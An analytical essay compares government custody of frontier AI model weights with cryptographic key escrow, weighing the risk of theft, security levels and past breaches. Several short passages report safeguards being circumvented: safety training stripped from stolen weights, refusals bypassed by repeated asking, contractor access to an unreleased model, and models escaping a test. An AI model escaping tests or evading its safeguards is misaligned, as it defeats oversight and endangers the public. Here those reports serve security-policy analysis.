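Much of this writing is about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over whether the military could use Claude for any lawful purpose. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic 72 hours to agree or lose a $200 million contract and be named a supply-chain risk. Anthropic refused, and three days later he carried out the threat. According to The Argument's *Anthropic is somehow both too dangerous to allow*, he had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic train a Claude that would obey military orders.

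*From Clipper Chips to Claude* (Lee, Loring and Ryan, 2026), a history by lawyers at Jones Walker, treats this dispute as the latest in a series that began with the Clipper chip and included the FBI's attempt to make Apple help open an iPhone and Google's 2018 decision not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The lawyers argue that changing a safety feature for one powerful user creates weaknesses that affect all users. This fits the Apple case fairly well, because software that opened one iPhone might have opened others, but it fits Anthropic less well, because a separate military Claude would have left the public version unchanged. The history also describes Clipper as mandatory, though it was voluntary, and doesn't discuss government copies of weights.

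Galligan, in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, comes closer to the subject of copies. He argues that others could replicate, steal or demand for themselves a Claude without the usual restrictions, whether Anthropic made it by special training or by adding a switch that turned refusals off. He admits that the analogy with encryption is imperfect, because a person either has the key to a cipher or doesn't, whereas people can sometimes talk a model out of its restrictions. He thinks this difference would make exceptions spread faster.

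Galligan may overstate how much an unrestricted version of Claude would add to the danger. It would save a thief some work, but as Gekker and colleagues warn, a thief could also remove the safeguards from the ordinary weights.

A dispute about how a government may use a model can still lead to a demand for the weights. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* interprets the Pentagon's position as a demand that the vendor give up its power to decide how it serves lawful users. It also argues that the "irrevocable" rights of use in emerging federal procurement standards amount to a demand for open weights. This second claim is probably too strong, since a contract could grant irrevocable rights and require the vendor to keep running the model. But a government that expected the vendor to break the contract would want a copy of the weights.

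Other writers draw on the encryption dispute to discuss governments keeping a technology away from people, whereas escrow was meant to let people have the technology while the government kept a way in. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* compares the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic with the old export controls on strong encryption. In *Locked Down*, Leicht calls the encryption fight perhaps the most obvious case of modern states failing to lock down a technology, but expects them to have more power over AI.

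*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) discusses escrow of identities rather than model weights. It considers a system for China in which the state could find out who is behind an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf. It accepts that a scheme requiring several keyholders to act together would resist abuse better than state escrow, and advises against escrow where courts can't restrain the authority that runs it. The privacy argument applies directly to an identity register, which exposes people much as Clipper's keys did, but much less to a file of weights.

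Bruce Schneier, one of the cryptographers who signed *Keys under doormats*, has written often about AI. The articles in his *Essays* (2026) are largely about democracy, surveillance and hacking. On the Pentagon dispute, *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recommends stronger legal protections around government procurement to anyone uncomfortable with the government forcing companies to allow unsafe uses.

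*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, August 2026) proposes turning the two companies into public agencies if investors abandon them. The essay mentions neither key escrow nor the theft of weights. Under this plan the government would own the weights, and no separate company would have its own copy. Schneier might still object to a law that made a private developer deposit a duplicate, but he evidently thinks a government should hold a model in some circumstances.

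The rest of this section applies the cryptographers' premises to government copies of weights. None of these writers made this comparison, and some might disagree with its conclusions.

### Another place to steal from

In 2015, Abelson and colleagues wrote that their analysis applied beyond keys to systems that give the police readable data directly, such as a special route into a social network. If their concern is any government route to something valuable, it seems to cover government copies of model weights too.

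*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights in a small number of places, such as the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, with security that holds even against insiders and that an outside party can verify. It warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years to develop. The paper is meant to help countries check how others use AI, but its advice would also count against storing a copy at a government site, unless that site replaced one of the developer's.

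A government site also has its own staff. Most of the researchers who share the supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory can presumably only send the model questions, but administrators have to install software on the machine and replace its disks. Even if these administrators are very reliable, any who can copy the weights are additional people a foreign intelligence service could bribe or blackmail, and the developer can't dismiss them.

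The danger grows if the government takes more than the weights. RAND distinguishes weights, which a developer can keep on secured servers, from algorithmic insights, the technical knowledge behind a model. Insights are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. In this respect they resemble Clipper's ten-byte keys more than a very large file of weights. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate would let officials ask for code as well as weights.

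Suppose five companies each store their latest model at the same government site. A spy who got into the site could take the best model without having to guess which company made it, as a spy attacking a single company must. If officials used the site to examine models before release, it would also contain unreleased ones. IAPS's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the theft of these internal models is the real risk to American interests.

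Adding models to a shared store makes it more attractive to spies only up to a point, a limit that did not apply to keys. Someone who has read Anna's messages may still want to read Ben's because they contain different information, but a spy who already has the best model has much less use for the fourth best.

Like escrowed keys, a working copy is also vulnerable because it has to be kept ready for use. In ordinary computing, a machine must decrypt the weights before it can compute with them, so a readable copy is inside the machine while physicists at Los Alamos are using o3. Gekker and colleagues think special hardware could make such a copy substantially harder to steal, but they don't consider it a complete solution. A sealed copy avoids this weakness as long as nobody opens it.

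### Keys give access, while weights are the asset

An escrowed key has almost no value apart from the users' messages it opens, whereas model weights are valuable in themselves. Gekker and colleagues report that training a leading model requires hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing, data and engineering. A government that copies the weights is therefore copying the developer's own property.

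An escrowed key gives access to other data, but a copy of a model's weights usually does not, which removes much of what made escrow objectionable to ordinary users. The exception is a model that somebody has trained further on private or secret records, such as a weapons laboratory's test results, because a copy of that model would also be a way to get at those records.

Keys and weights also age differently. An escrow key opens more data each time somebody uses it to protect another message, and it still opens those messages a year later. Schneier and Sanders point out that leading AI models lose their commercial value within months as newer ones appear. A rival company might therefore find little worth buying in a collection of last year's models. But an old model could still help someone carry out an attack, so its price doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it could do.

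Escrow would have required changes to the products everyone used. According to Abelson and colleagues, the NSA tested telephone switches built to comply with wiretapping rules and found security problems in every switch submitted. The American government also bought commercial communications equipment, so weaknesses in it could have exposed government secrets. Sending a copy of o3 to Los Alamos, by contrast, doesn't add a flaw to the version of ChatGPT that customers use.

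A theft could still harm the customer. Gekker and colleagues warn that a thief could redistribute a version without safeguards, and criminals might use it against people who had never bought anything from the developer. The absence of a flaw in the product therefore answers one part of the cryptographers' case but not the argument about theft.

Hosted access can resemble an encryption back door more closely than a copy of the weights does. When a developer turns off safeguards for a government tester, its systems need a setting that treats that tester differently. An intruder who gained control of that setting might be able to turn off the safeguards for himself. Galligan's warning about a switch therefore applies more directly to hosted access than to a securely stored copy. Running the tests on separate machines would reduce the risk.

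State copies would also involve far fewer organisations. Only a few companies make the most advanced closed models, and a government might hold the copies at one or two sites. That is closer to the London bank with spare keys for its employees' laptops than to a worldwide escrow system. State copies should cost much less than such a system, although a site that runs a large model still needs many expensive computers.

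The bank wanted its spare keys, but a developer may not want to give up its weights. If a law required a sealed copy, an unwilling developer could submit an incomplete or broken file. Officials could detect this by decrypting the file and running it, but the sealed copy would then briefly become a working copy. They could instead watch the developer test the model and seal it, but they would then have to trust the developer's equipment.

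Perhaps the most important difference is that a developer already has to keep readable weights on its own machines or its cloud partner's for as long as it sells access to the model. Escrow, by contrast, preserves session keys that phones would otherwise delete. A government copy of the weights therefore adds to an existing risk, and how much it adds depends on whether the government's site is easier to break into than the developer's.

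### The premises one by one

The table compares each arrangement with a baseline in which the developer keeps its weights secret and the government has no access. "Holds" means the arrangement creates much the same problem as an escrowed key. "Partly" means the problem is smaller or arises only under certain conditions.

| Premise about escrowed keys | Sealed copy | Working copy | Hosted access |
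|---|---|---|---|
| **New path:** there is another secret to steal | Partly: there is a second file, but a thief also needs its key | Holds: readable weights are on more machines | Fails: there is no second file, though a thief could misuse an account |
| **Insiders:** people with access can abuse it | Partly: guards and keyholders could conspire, but nobody needs to open the file routinely | Holds: administrators may be able to copy the weights | Partly: officials can misuse the model but can't take it away |
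| **Concentrated target:** one theft exposes a great deal | Partly: this applies if one vault holds several firms' models | Partly: this applies if one site runs several firms' models | Fails: each firm keeps its own weights |
| **Forward secrecy:** a later theft opens earlier data | Partly: a thief can keep the encrypted file and wait for the key | Fails, unless someone has trained the copy on secret records | Fails: the weights don't open old messages |
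| **Forgery:** a person who can read can also forge | Fails: weights don't prove who sent a message | Partly: an intruder could alter the copy and mislead its users | Fails: an official's account doesn't let an intruder pose as the developer |
| **Complexity:** the access system introduces mistakes | Partly: the vault is simple, but someone has to check each deposit | Partly: the installation is large, but there are few of them | Partly: special accounts may have safeguards turned off |
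| **Ready access:** quick use prevents the safest storage | Fails: opening the vault can take days | Holds: the weights are readable whenever the model runs | Fails: the developer keeps its weights ready anyway |
| **Jurisdiction:** other governments want the same access | Partly: they may ask, but the developer's home government can object | Partly: the same applies, and each copy adds a working site | Partly: they may want accounts, but these add no copies |
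| **Escape:** the intended targets avoid the system | Fails for a backup, which isn't aimed at anyone | Partly: developers may avoid tests, but the government's own work has no such target | Partly: developers may avoid tests |

The case against escrow applies most strongly to the working copy. Three of its nine premises hold for that copy, and only the one about forward secrecy generally fails. None holds fully for a sealed copy or for hosted access. Counting premises gives only a rough comparison, because some matter more than others. For example, a new path to readable weights matters more than a fault in the paperwork for a vault.

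Some of the verdicts depend on details that the table can't show. Forward secrecy, for example, matters for a sealed copy too. If a thief copies the encrypted file in 2027 and steals its key in 2029, he can open the 2027 model, just as a thief with an escrow agent's key can open recordings of Anna's old messages. Changing the vault's key in 2028 would not help, because his copy would still open with the old one. The model might be less useful to him after the delay, whereas an old message can be as revealing as ever.

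*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes model locking, which would make the weights case more like key escrow. Locking could deter theft, because a stolen file would be useless without the oversight body's key. But if that body used one key for every company's models, that key would be the kind of concentrated target the cryptographers described. Separate keys would limit the loss from any one theft, as they would have for escrow.

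The premise about forgery carries over least. The key that Anna and Ben share also authenticates their messages, but a customer's computer recognises OpenAI's servers by keys that are not part of the model's weights. Someone who stole the weights could use them to run an imitation service, but not to answer customers who connect to the real one.

A dishonest administrator could alter a government's working copy so that it gave bad advice. Officials could detect this by separately storing a fingerprint, a short number computed from the original file. The fingerprint stops matching if anyone changes the file, even when the government deliberately trains the model further, so officials would need a new fingerprint after every approved change.

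A developer's home country has more control over model weights than it had over messages. Several governments could claim the key to one international call, but a model usually has only one home government. That government may be able to forbid the model's export, as the US government showed when it cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5. Other governments still have reasons to want copies. *Sovereign by necessity?* advises countries to keep weights they have obtained lawfully, along with the machines to run them, because another government's policy could make a model unavailable. That advice concerns published models, but the same worry applies to closed ones.

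### Who would try to escape?

Clipper was aimed at criminals, who could avoid it by using other encryption. A government copy of a model's weights might have no such target. Scientists at Los Alamos who use o3 to study plutonium, for example, want the model to work and have no reason to avoid it.

Testing is different because a developer may want to keep its model away from officials. The American review of models before release covers only closed models, so a developer can avoid it by publishing the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that Muse Spark 1.2 should have to undergo the same testing as Muse Spark 1.1, even though Meta plans to publish its weights. Publication gives everyone the weights, including the government, but officials get them too late to prevent the release.

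Users can also move to other models when a government restricts the ones they want. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that closing access to published models pushes people towards poorly governed models and towards services in other countries. This is a serious objection to some controls on AI but a weak one to a government copy, which doesn't stop anyone else from using the model.

### What the answer depends on

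A government copy of a model's weights gives thieves a second target, but how much risk it adds depends on how well each copy is guarded. If Los Alamos guards its copy of o3 much better than OpenAI guards its own, a spy will probably go after OpenAI's copy, and the additional risk may be small. The risk could be considerable if the laboratory is easier to break into. Estimating the added risk therefore requires evidence of how often a thief who failed against the developer would succeed against the government.

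The damage from a theft depends partly on how soon other people would have had a similar model anyway. In an essay on the escape of OpenAI's models from a test in July 2026, Schneier argued that attempts at control were futile and that policy should turn to defence. If he is right, the theft of one model may add fairly little to the damage that was already going to happen. IAPS takes almost the opposite view, that the United States can maintain its lead if it protects its models. In that case a single theft could give away an advantage the country had a real chance of keeping, especially since a developer can't change stolen weights the way it can change a stolen key.

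The remaining uncertainty is what governments would do with the copies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* observes that the term "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies, and "custody" has a similar problem. A law might allow officials to keep a sealed copy for emergencies, and a later government might decide to run it every day. The weights would then be readable and more insiders would have access to them, even though the public had accepted only a sealed copy.

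## How much a second copy raises the chance of theft

A little arithmetic shows how the risks from two copies combine. Let p be the chance that someone steals the weights from the developer in a given year, and q the chance that someone steals them from the state site. The developer then keeps its copy safe with probability 1 − p, and the government with probability 1 − q. If the two risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one place makes a theft at the other neither more nor less likely, both copies stay safe with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The chance that a thief gets at least one copy is:

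```
1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)
```

No reliable public figures exist for either risk, so the percentages in these examples are invented. Suppose the developer's risk of theft is 10% a year and the government's is 5%. The chance that both copies stay safe is 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the chance that at least one is stolen is 14.5%. This is slightly less than 15% because there is a 0.5% chance that thieves steal both copies, and the second theft gives them nothing new.

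If the developer's copy had a 10% risk of theft and five governments each held a copy with a 5% risk, the chance of at least one theft would be about 30.4% (1 − 0.90 × 0.95⁵), roughly three times the risk from the developer's copy alone.

One government copy raises the yearly chance of theft by q(1 − p), the chance that the government's copy is stolen in a year when the developer's is not. The table gives this increase for several invented pairs of risks.

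| Developer's yearly risk | State site's yearly risk | Chance of losing at least one copy | Added by the state copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 0.9 points |
| 10% | 5% | 14.5% | 4.5 points |
| 40% | 5% | 43% | 3 points |
| 1% | 5% | 5.95% | 4.95 points |

A government copy adds the most risk when the developer guards its own weights well. If the developer's copy has a 40% chance of being stolen, a government copy with a 5% chance makes little difference. If the developer's risk is only 1%, the same government copy makes a theft about six times as likely. A copy that adds little risk today could therefore become the weak point later if developers improve their security and the government doesn't.

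### When the two risks are linked

The two risks are probably not independent. If OpenAI and Los Alamos use the same chips and some of the same software, a flaw that lets a spy into one may let him into the other. At one extreme, thieves steal from the state site only in years when they also steal from the developer, and the total chance of theft stays at 10%. At the other extreme, the two thefts never happen in the same year, perhaps because a spy who already has the file doesn't bother to steal it again, and the total is 15%.

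If the two estimates are right, the chance of at least one theft must be between 10% and 15%, however the two risks are linked. That range is fairly narrow, so an error in p or q could easily matter more than an error about the link. For example, if shared flaws explain most of the government's 5% risk, the chance of a theft from the government in a year with no theft from the developer might be only 2%. The total would then be 10% + 0.90 × 2%, or 11.8%.

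The estimate for the state site also has to include the risk of theft during delivery. OpenAI's weights reportedly went to Los Alamos in locked briefcases, and a government that wanted current models would need a new delivery for each version. Four deliveries a year, each with a 0.5% chance of theft, would carry a combined risk of about 2%, on top of the risk of theft from the site itself. A sealed copy should be safer once it arrives, especially if several people each hold part of its key.

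### Could state help cancel the added risk?

People who think the state is the better guard may answer that a government with its own copy would also help the developer protect the original. In the main example, that help would have to bring the total risk of theft back down to 10% to make up for the second copy. With the state site's risk still at 5%, the developer's risk would have to fall by almost half, from 10% to about 5.3% (1 − 0.90/0.95).

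Five government copies carry a combined theft risk of 22.6% even if the developer's own copy could never be stolen, so no amount of help to the developer would be enough to offset that risk.

The government could also help without taking a copy. The NSA could advise a developer on keeping out foreign spies, and if this cut the developer's risk to 5.3%, the total risk would be 5.3% rather than 10%. The break-even figure therefore supports a state copy only if the government would refuse to help without one, or if holding a copy would make its help better.

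If a developer moved its weights to the state site, ran its model only there and kept no other copy, the total risk in the example would be 5%, half of what it was before. This is closer to what Aschenbrenner had in mind when he argued for stronger protection by the state. But a company with customers around the world may find it hard to serve them all from one guarded site.

### RAND's security levels

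RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is the most detailed public account of what protects weights. RAND interviewed more than thirty specialists from government, AI companies and the security industry for it. The report sorts attackers into five classes and defines a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | One of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Controls and logs on access to sensitive files |
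| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and dishonest insiders | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

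These levels don't convert into a yearly chance of theft. A company at SL3 may go a year without a theft because its defences worked, or because no foreign state tried. The yearly risk also depends on the number of attempts. If each operation has a 2% chance of success and spies mount five a year, the risk is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%.

RAND listed 38 ways to get at weights, including bribery, stolen passwords and armed break-ins. One was to find an additional copy with weaker protection, which would let a thief take the weights even if the rest of the developer's security were excellent. RAND therefore recommends that, from SL2 upwards, developers keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) counts 44 ways to steal technical know-how, which would matter if a government took a developer's code as well.

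A government site may have one advantage over a developer, which usually has to keep its model online for customers. Los Alamos has no need to connect its copy of o3 to the internet, and without a connection, an intruder would have to find another way to reach the copy or get help from someone inside.

But a classified network is not enough for SL5. RAND's requirements for that level include protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, but also supervision of everyone who enters and eight independent layers of security. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

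The specialists agreed fairly well about the lower levels and much less about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the strongest states. Since people with this much experience disagree so widely, an outsider choosing between 5% and 20% for either site is mostly guessing.

### How well developers protect weights now

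In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo wrote that no existing facility, government or private, could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against the most capable states. He proposed a national programme that would include a highly secure data centre, owned by the government and run with private partners, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. His claim calls for some caution because he was arguing for funding and urgent action, but it is consistent with the findings of RAND's 2024 study, on which he was first author.

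Nevo also found the companies' published plans weak. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for models that made chemical or biological terrorism much more likely. A company's actual security may be better than its published plan.

A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, put the leading developers at roughly SL3. If that is right, they can probably stop criminal gangs and most insiders, but can't count on stopping a foreign intelligence service. The commentary described some of Anthropic's measures as closer to SL4, such as limits on how much data can leave its network.

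It also listed recent lapses. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system. In early 2026 Anthropic accidentally published source code for its programming tool Claude Code, and in April an unauthorised group reportedly reached its Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key, and that the route to its models had stayed open for several weeks. The two accounts of Mythos Preview may describe the same incident.

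None of these intruders is known to have taken any weights. The contractors could use Mythos Preview but could not copy it, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route. Their access shows that a company can overlook a way in. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had not considered the contractors' platforms a source of risk in its first risk assessment, in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a security standard the company adopted partly to protect its weights. Anthropic's levels are separate from RAND's, despite the similar name. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, says the company hopes to remain "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights, but can't promise a specific level of protection against future attackers. The few foreign services that matter most here could easily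 fall outside "most attackers."

In May 2026 Anthropic was sceptical that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had not yet given the same attention to the prototypes' physical security. If the isolation work succeeds, p should fall at Anthropic, and a government copy would account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

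A developer may also have several copies already, in which case the state's copy would be one more among them. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that some developers' weights were sometimes still on researchers' own machines, though he expected this to become less common. Still, a developer can delete a stray copy from an employee's laptop but probably not one that a government wants to keep.

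Attackers are improving too. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic concluded in September 2026 that AI had removed state hackers' advantage in skill over lone criminals. Anthropic was describing misuse it had caught on its own models, so this may not be true of hacking in general. If it is even partly true, more attackers now belong in the upper classes of RAND's 2024 scale, and a site that was secure enough in 2024 may not be now.

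### Two models that leaked

In 2024 RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked permanently. The cases involved the American company Meta and the French company Mistral.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both came from copies outside the developer's own systems, so neither required breaking into the developer. Meta sent LLaMA's weights to approved researchers in early 2023, and somebody posted them online about a week later. In early 2024, Mistral's chief executive said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

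These cases resemble what people fear with state copies, because a developer trusted someone else with its weights and the weights leaked. But these weights were rather easy to leak, since Meta gave LLaMA to many researchers with little supervision and neither company treated its model like a military secret. A guarded copy at one laboratory should be much safer. The leaks show that a recipient may be the weak point, but they don't give a useful estimate of q for a government site.

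### Wiretap systems that others used

The cryptographers' evidence came mostly from telephone companies. Abelson and colleagues report that insiders at Telecom Italia apparently enabled the wiretapping of about 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006, including judges, journalists, and business and political leaders. The motive seems to have been money, perhaps including blackmail. The insiders apparently abused a means of access meant for the police, and they needed no help from a foreign hacker.

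In Greece, unknown people tapped the mobile phones of about 100 senior officials, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. Vodafone Greece had bought a telephone switch from the Swedish company Ericsson without paying for its wiretapping features, but an upgrade in 2003 added them. Because Vodafone had never arranged to use these features, it lacked the matching auditing tools. The intruders switched the wiretapping on, and Vodafone noticed only when some text messages failed.

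The Greek case strongly supports the cryptographers' general claim, because the intruders used the access built for the government. It is much weaker evidence about weights. Vodafone didn't know that it had to protect the wiretapping features, whereas a laboratory that accepts a secret model's weights knows exactly what it has. The intruders also needed to keep listening for months, while someone stealing weights has to succeed only once.

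In a more recent case, US officials disclosed in late 2024 that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several American telephone companies. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that October that the hackers had reached systems the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency said in November that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a small number of people in politics and government, and copied some information that police had requested under court orders.

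Salt Typhoon therefore reached the wiretap systems, among other things, but the officials did not say that it had used them to get in. The hackers may have entered through ordinary flaws in the companies' networks and found the wiretap systems once inside. Even so, those systems contained a list of wiretaps, which is especially valuable to a foreign service because Beijing could learn from it which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

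The response has been slow. Officials still describe Salt Typhoon as a threat, according to *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). On 24 September 2026, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write security guidelines for telephone companies within 18 months of its passage. Companies could choose whether to follow the guidelines and whether to have an outside assessor certify their security. By then, the Federal Communications Commission had withdrawn safeguards it adopted after the attack, according to *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

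Nearly two years after a breach that Warner calls the worst in the history of American telephone networks, the main proposal was a bill to start writing voluntary guidelines. Warner and Cruz think such guidelines can adapt faster than fixed rules, and they may be right. Still, the government had required private companies to keep wiretap systems ready and was slow to require security for them. It might be as slow to require security for model weights if it left its copies with contractors, though it would have more direct control over its own laboratories.

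### Secrets taken from Google and the government

Google's loss in 2010 resembles part of the Salt Typhoon case. Abelson and colleagues recount that Chinese hackers got into the company and looked at its database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which Chinese agents the American authorities were watching. RAND describes the wider campaign, Operation Aurora, as a phishing attack, in which hackers trick employees into opening a harmful message or link. Google had these records, which were worth looking for, because of the government's access, although the hackers did not get in through that access.

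In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that hackers had stolen personnel files and background investigations. It later said the background files covered about 21.5 million people. Many agencies had depended on this one office, so its weak security exposed employees of all of them. A government site that held the latest models of several developers would expose those developers in a similar way.

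The OPM theft may also make other thefts easier. Abelson and colleagues warned that the files would give outsiders long-term leverage over government employees, including any who later ran an exceptional access system. A background file may list a person's debts, relatives abroad or past drug use. If the administrators of a government site had files at OPM in 2015, a foreign intelligence service may already know which of them to approach.

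OPM's computers were not built to protect secrets from the most determined spies, so the theft is weaker evidence about the security of a classified site. The NSA is a better comparison. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and it released more in 2017. No one has publicly established whether the group's members were outside hackers, had help from an insider or found the tools on an unprotected computer. The tools were the agency's own files, not a system that the government had required companies to build for access to encrypted messages.

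The CIA lost hacking tools too. WikiLeaks published a large collection of them in March 2017, and a court later convicted a former CIA programmer of the leak. RAND cited both agencies' losses as evidence that an organisation can spend heavily on security and still suffer a serious breach.

Hacking tools, like model weights, are files that a thief can copy without the owner noticing and use without any further data. The agencies that held these tools had secure buildings, vetted staff and a strong interest in protecting them. People cite the same advantages when they argue that the state would guard weights better than a company can.

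The size of model weights can make them harder to steal over a network, though. RAND estimates that the most advanced models take up terabytes. If a network limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than eighteen days to send out a two-terabyte file, and guards might notice. The thief could send out a collection of hacking tools in minutes. But the limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, since a pocket-sized one can hold two terabytes. A state site would need to control drives at least as strictly as network connections.

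| Case | What intruders or insiders took | Was government access the way in? | How well the case matches a state copy of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom Italia, 1996–2006 | Calls of about 6,000 people | Apparently | Poorly: a telephone company ran the system |
| Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005 | Calls of about 100 officials | Yes | Poorly: the company had not arranged to use the feature |
| Google, 2010 | Records of surveillance targets | No, but it was the reason the records existed | Poorly: a company held the records |
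| OPM, 2015 | Personnel and background files | No | Partly: the government held files for many agencies |
| NSA, 2016–2017 | Hacking tools | No | Fairly well: a secret agency lost files that anyone could copy and use |
| US telephone companies, 2024 | Call records, some communications and police requests | Unclear, though the hackers reached wiretap systems | Poorly: companies ran the networks |

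The Greek and Italian cases best support the cryptographers' claim about access, but they are among the poorest matches for weights. The NSA case is the closest match. It had nothing to do with exceptional access, but it supports the simpler point that governments sometimes fail to protect their own most valuable files. That point matters more for a state copy of weights than the claim about access does.

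### How far the record can be trusted

We can't estimate q from a list of known failures, because the list leaves out the successes. The NSA presumably has many secrets that nobody has stolen, and newspapers don't report those. To calculate a theft rate from the Shadow Brokers case, we would need to know how many similar collections American agencies held, for how many years, and how many of them spies tried to steal.

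The list also leaves out thefts that stayed secret. Many of the national security specialists who spoke to RAND said that the great majority of the most capable state attacks they knew of had never become public. The NSA's loss became public because the Shadow Brokers wanted attention, but a spy who copied a model would want to use it quietly. The list therefore makes government sites look worse than they are in one respect and better in another, and it's hard to tell which effect is larger.

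The brief experience with government copies of weights doesn't help much either. No theft of o3's weights from Los Alamos appears to have become public. Suppose ten different laboratories each held such a copy. If each copy had an independent 5% risk of theft per year, there would be about a 60% chance of a year with no thefts. With a 1% risk, the chance would be about 90%. Such a year would therefore do little to show whether the true risk was 1% or 5%, even if no theft had gone undetected.

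Test attacks by friendly teams would provide better evidence. Nevo proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA try to break into important AI systems using real espionage methods, including physical intrusion and tests with an insider's login. If the same teams attacked both a developer and the government site proposed for a copy of its weights, officials could compare their security and see how often a team that failed at the developer succeeded at the government site.

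Until someone does this and publishes at least a summary, the evidence supports only a modest conclusion. Developers' defences are probably not good enough to stop a determined foreign state, so the existing copy is at considerable risk. After the losses at the NSA and the CIA, it is unreasonable to assume that a copy at a classified site would be at almost no risk. A government that wants its own copy should therefore have to show that its site is much harder to steal from than the developer's, and a security clearance for the building is not enough evidence of that.

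## What a theft would cost and whether it could be undone

A theft matters less if the victim can undo it. An escrow agent that loses a key can revoke it, much as someone cancels a lost bank card, but a developer can't cancel a stolen copy of its weights. The copy may lose much of its value within a year as better models appear, though, whereas an old message exposed by a stolen key can stay dangerous to its writer for decades.

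### Replacing a stolen key

An escrow agent that discovers its key was stolen can protect later messages by changing the key, but the thief can still read any messages they have already recorded. The agent has to send the new public key to every phone that uses the service, and the thief can keep reading the messages each phone sends until it receives that key.

Replacing a leaked Clipper key would probably have meant replacing the chip, because the factory built the key into it. Abelson and colleagues asked how anyone would change police keys already installed on the phones of 2015, and noted that security flaws in hardware people have bought are expensive and often infeasible to fix.

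A real theft of this kind happened in 2011, when intruders took the "seed keys" of the security company RSA, the secret numbers behind the small devices that its customers' employees used to log in. Abelson and colleagues considered this far more serious than North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony, which got bigger headlines, because other organisations' security depended on those keys. RSA's customers could at least replace the devices.

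### A copy that nobody can switch off

Suppose a spy copies a model's weights from a government laboratory in January, and the laboratory finds out in March. It can fix the security flaw he used, which protects the next model, but it can't do anything to his copy. That copy runs without contacting the developer, so withdrawing the model from sale would only take it away from customers.

In June 2026, Anthropic could disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide because customers used them through hosted services. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. They also have no control over a stolen copy, even if the thief never publishes it.

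The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring. The stolen model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but according to Gekker and colleagues, researchers have removed such training with relatively few examples while keeping the model's full abilities. Sometimes removing it is unnecessary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, whose weights are published, for its study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model refused some of the hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

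A sealed copy is the exception, because a thief who has only the encrypted drive still needs the key. If the keyholders learn of the theft in time, they can destroy every copy of the key, and the stolen file stays useless unless someone breaks the cipher. The developer can then deposit the model again under a new key. Destroying the old key works only if the thief doesn't already have it and nobody has kept a spare.

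### Who bears the loss

A stolen escrow key harms the system's users, because a thief who has recorded their messages may be able to read them. Most of those users had no say in who kept the key. Stealing a model's weights, by contrast, normally doesn't expose customers' conversations.

A theft would end the developer's exclusive hold on the model. A rival could probably not sell the stolen model openly in America or Europe, where the developer could sue, but it might sell it elsewhere. If the thief got the weights from a government site, the developer would bear a loss it could not have prevented. The speaker in *Security* considers the lost intellectual property the smaller part of the harm.

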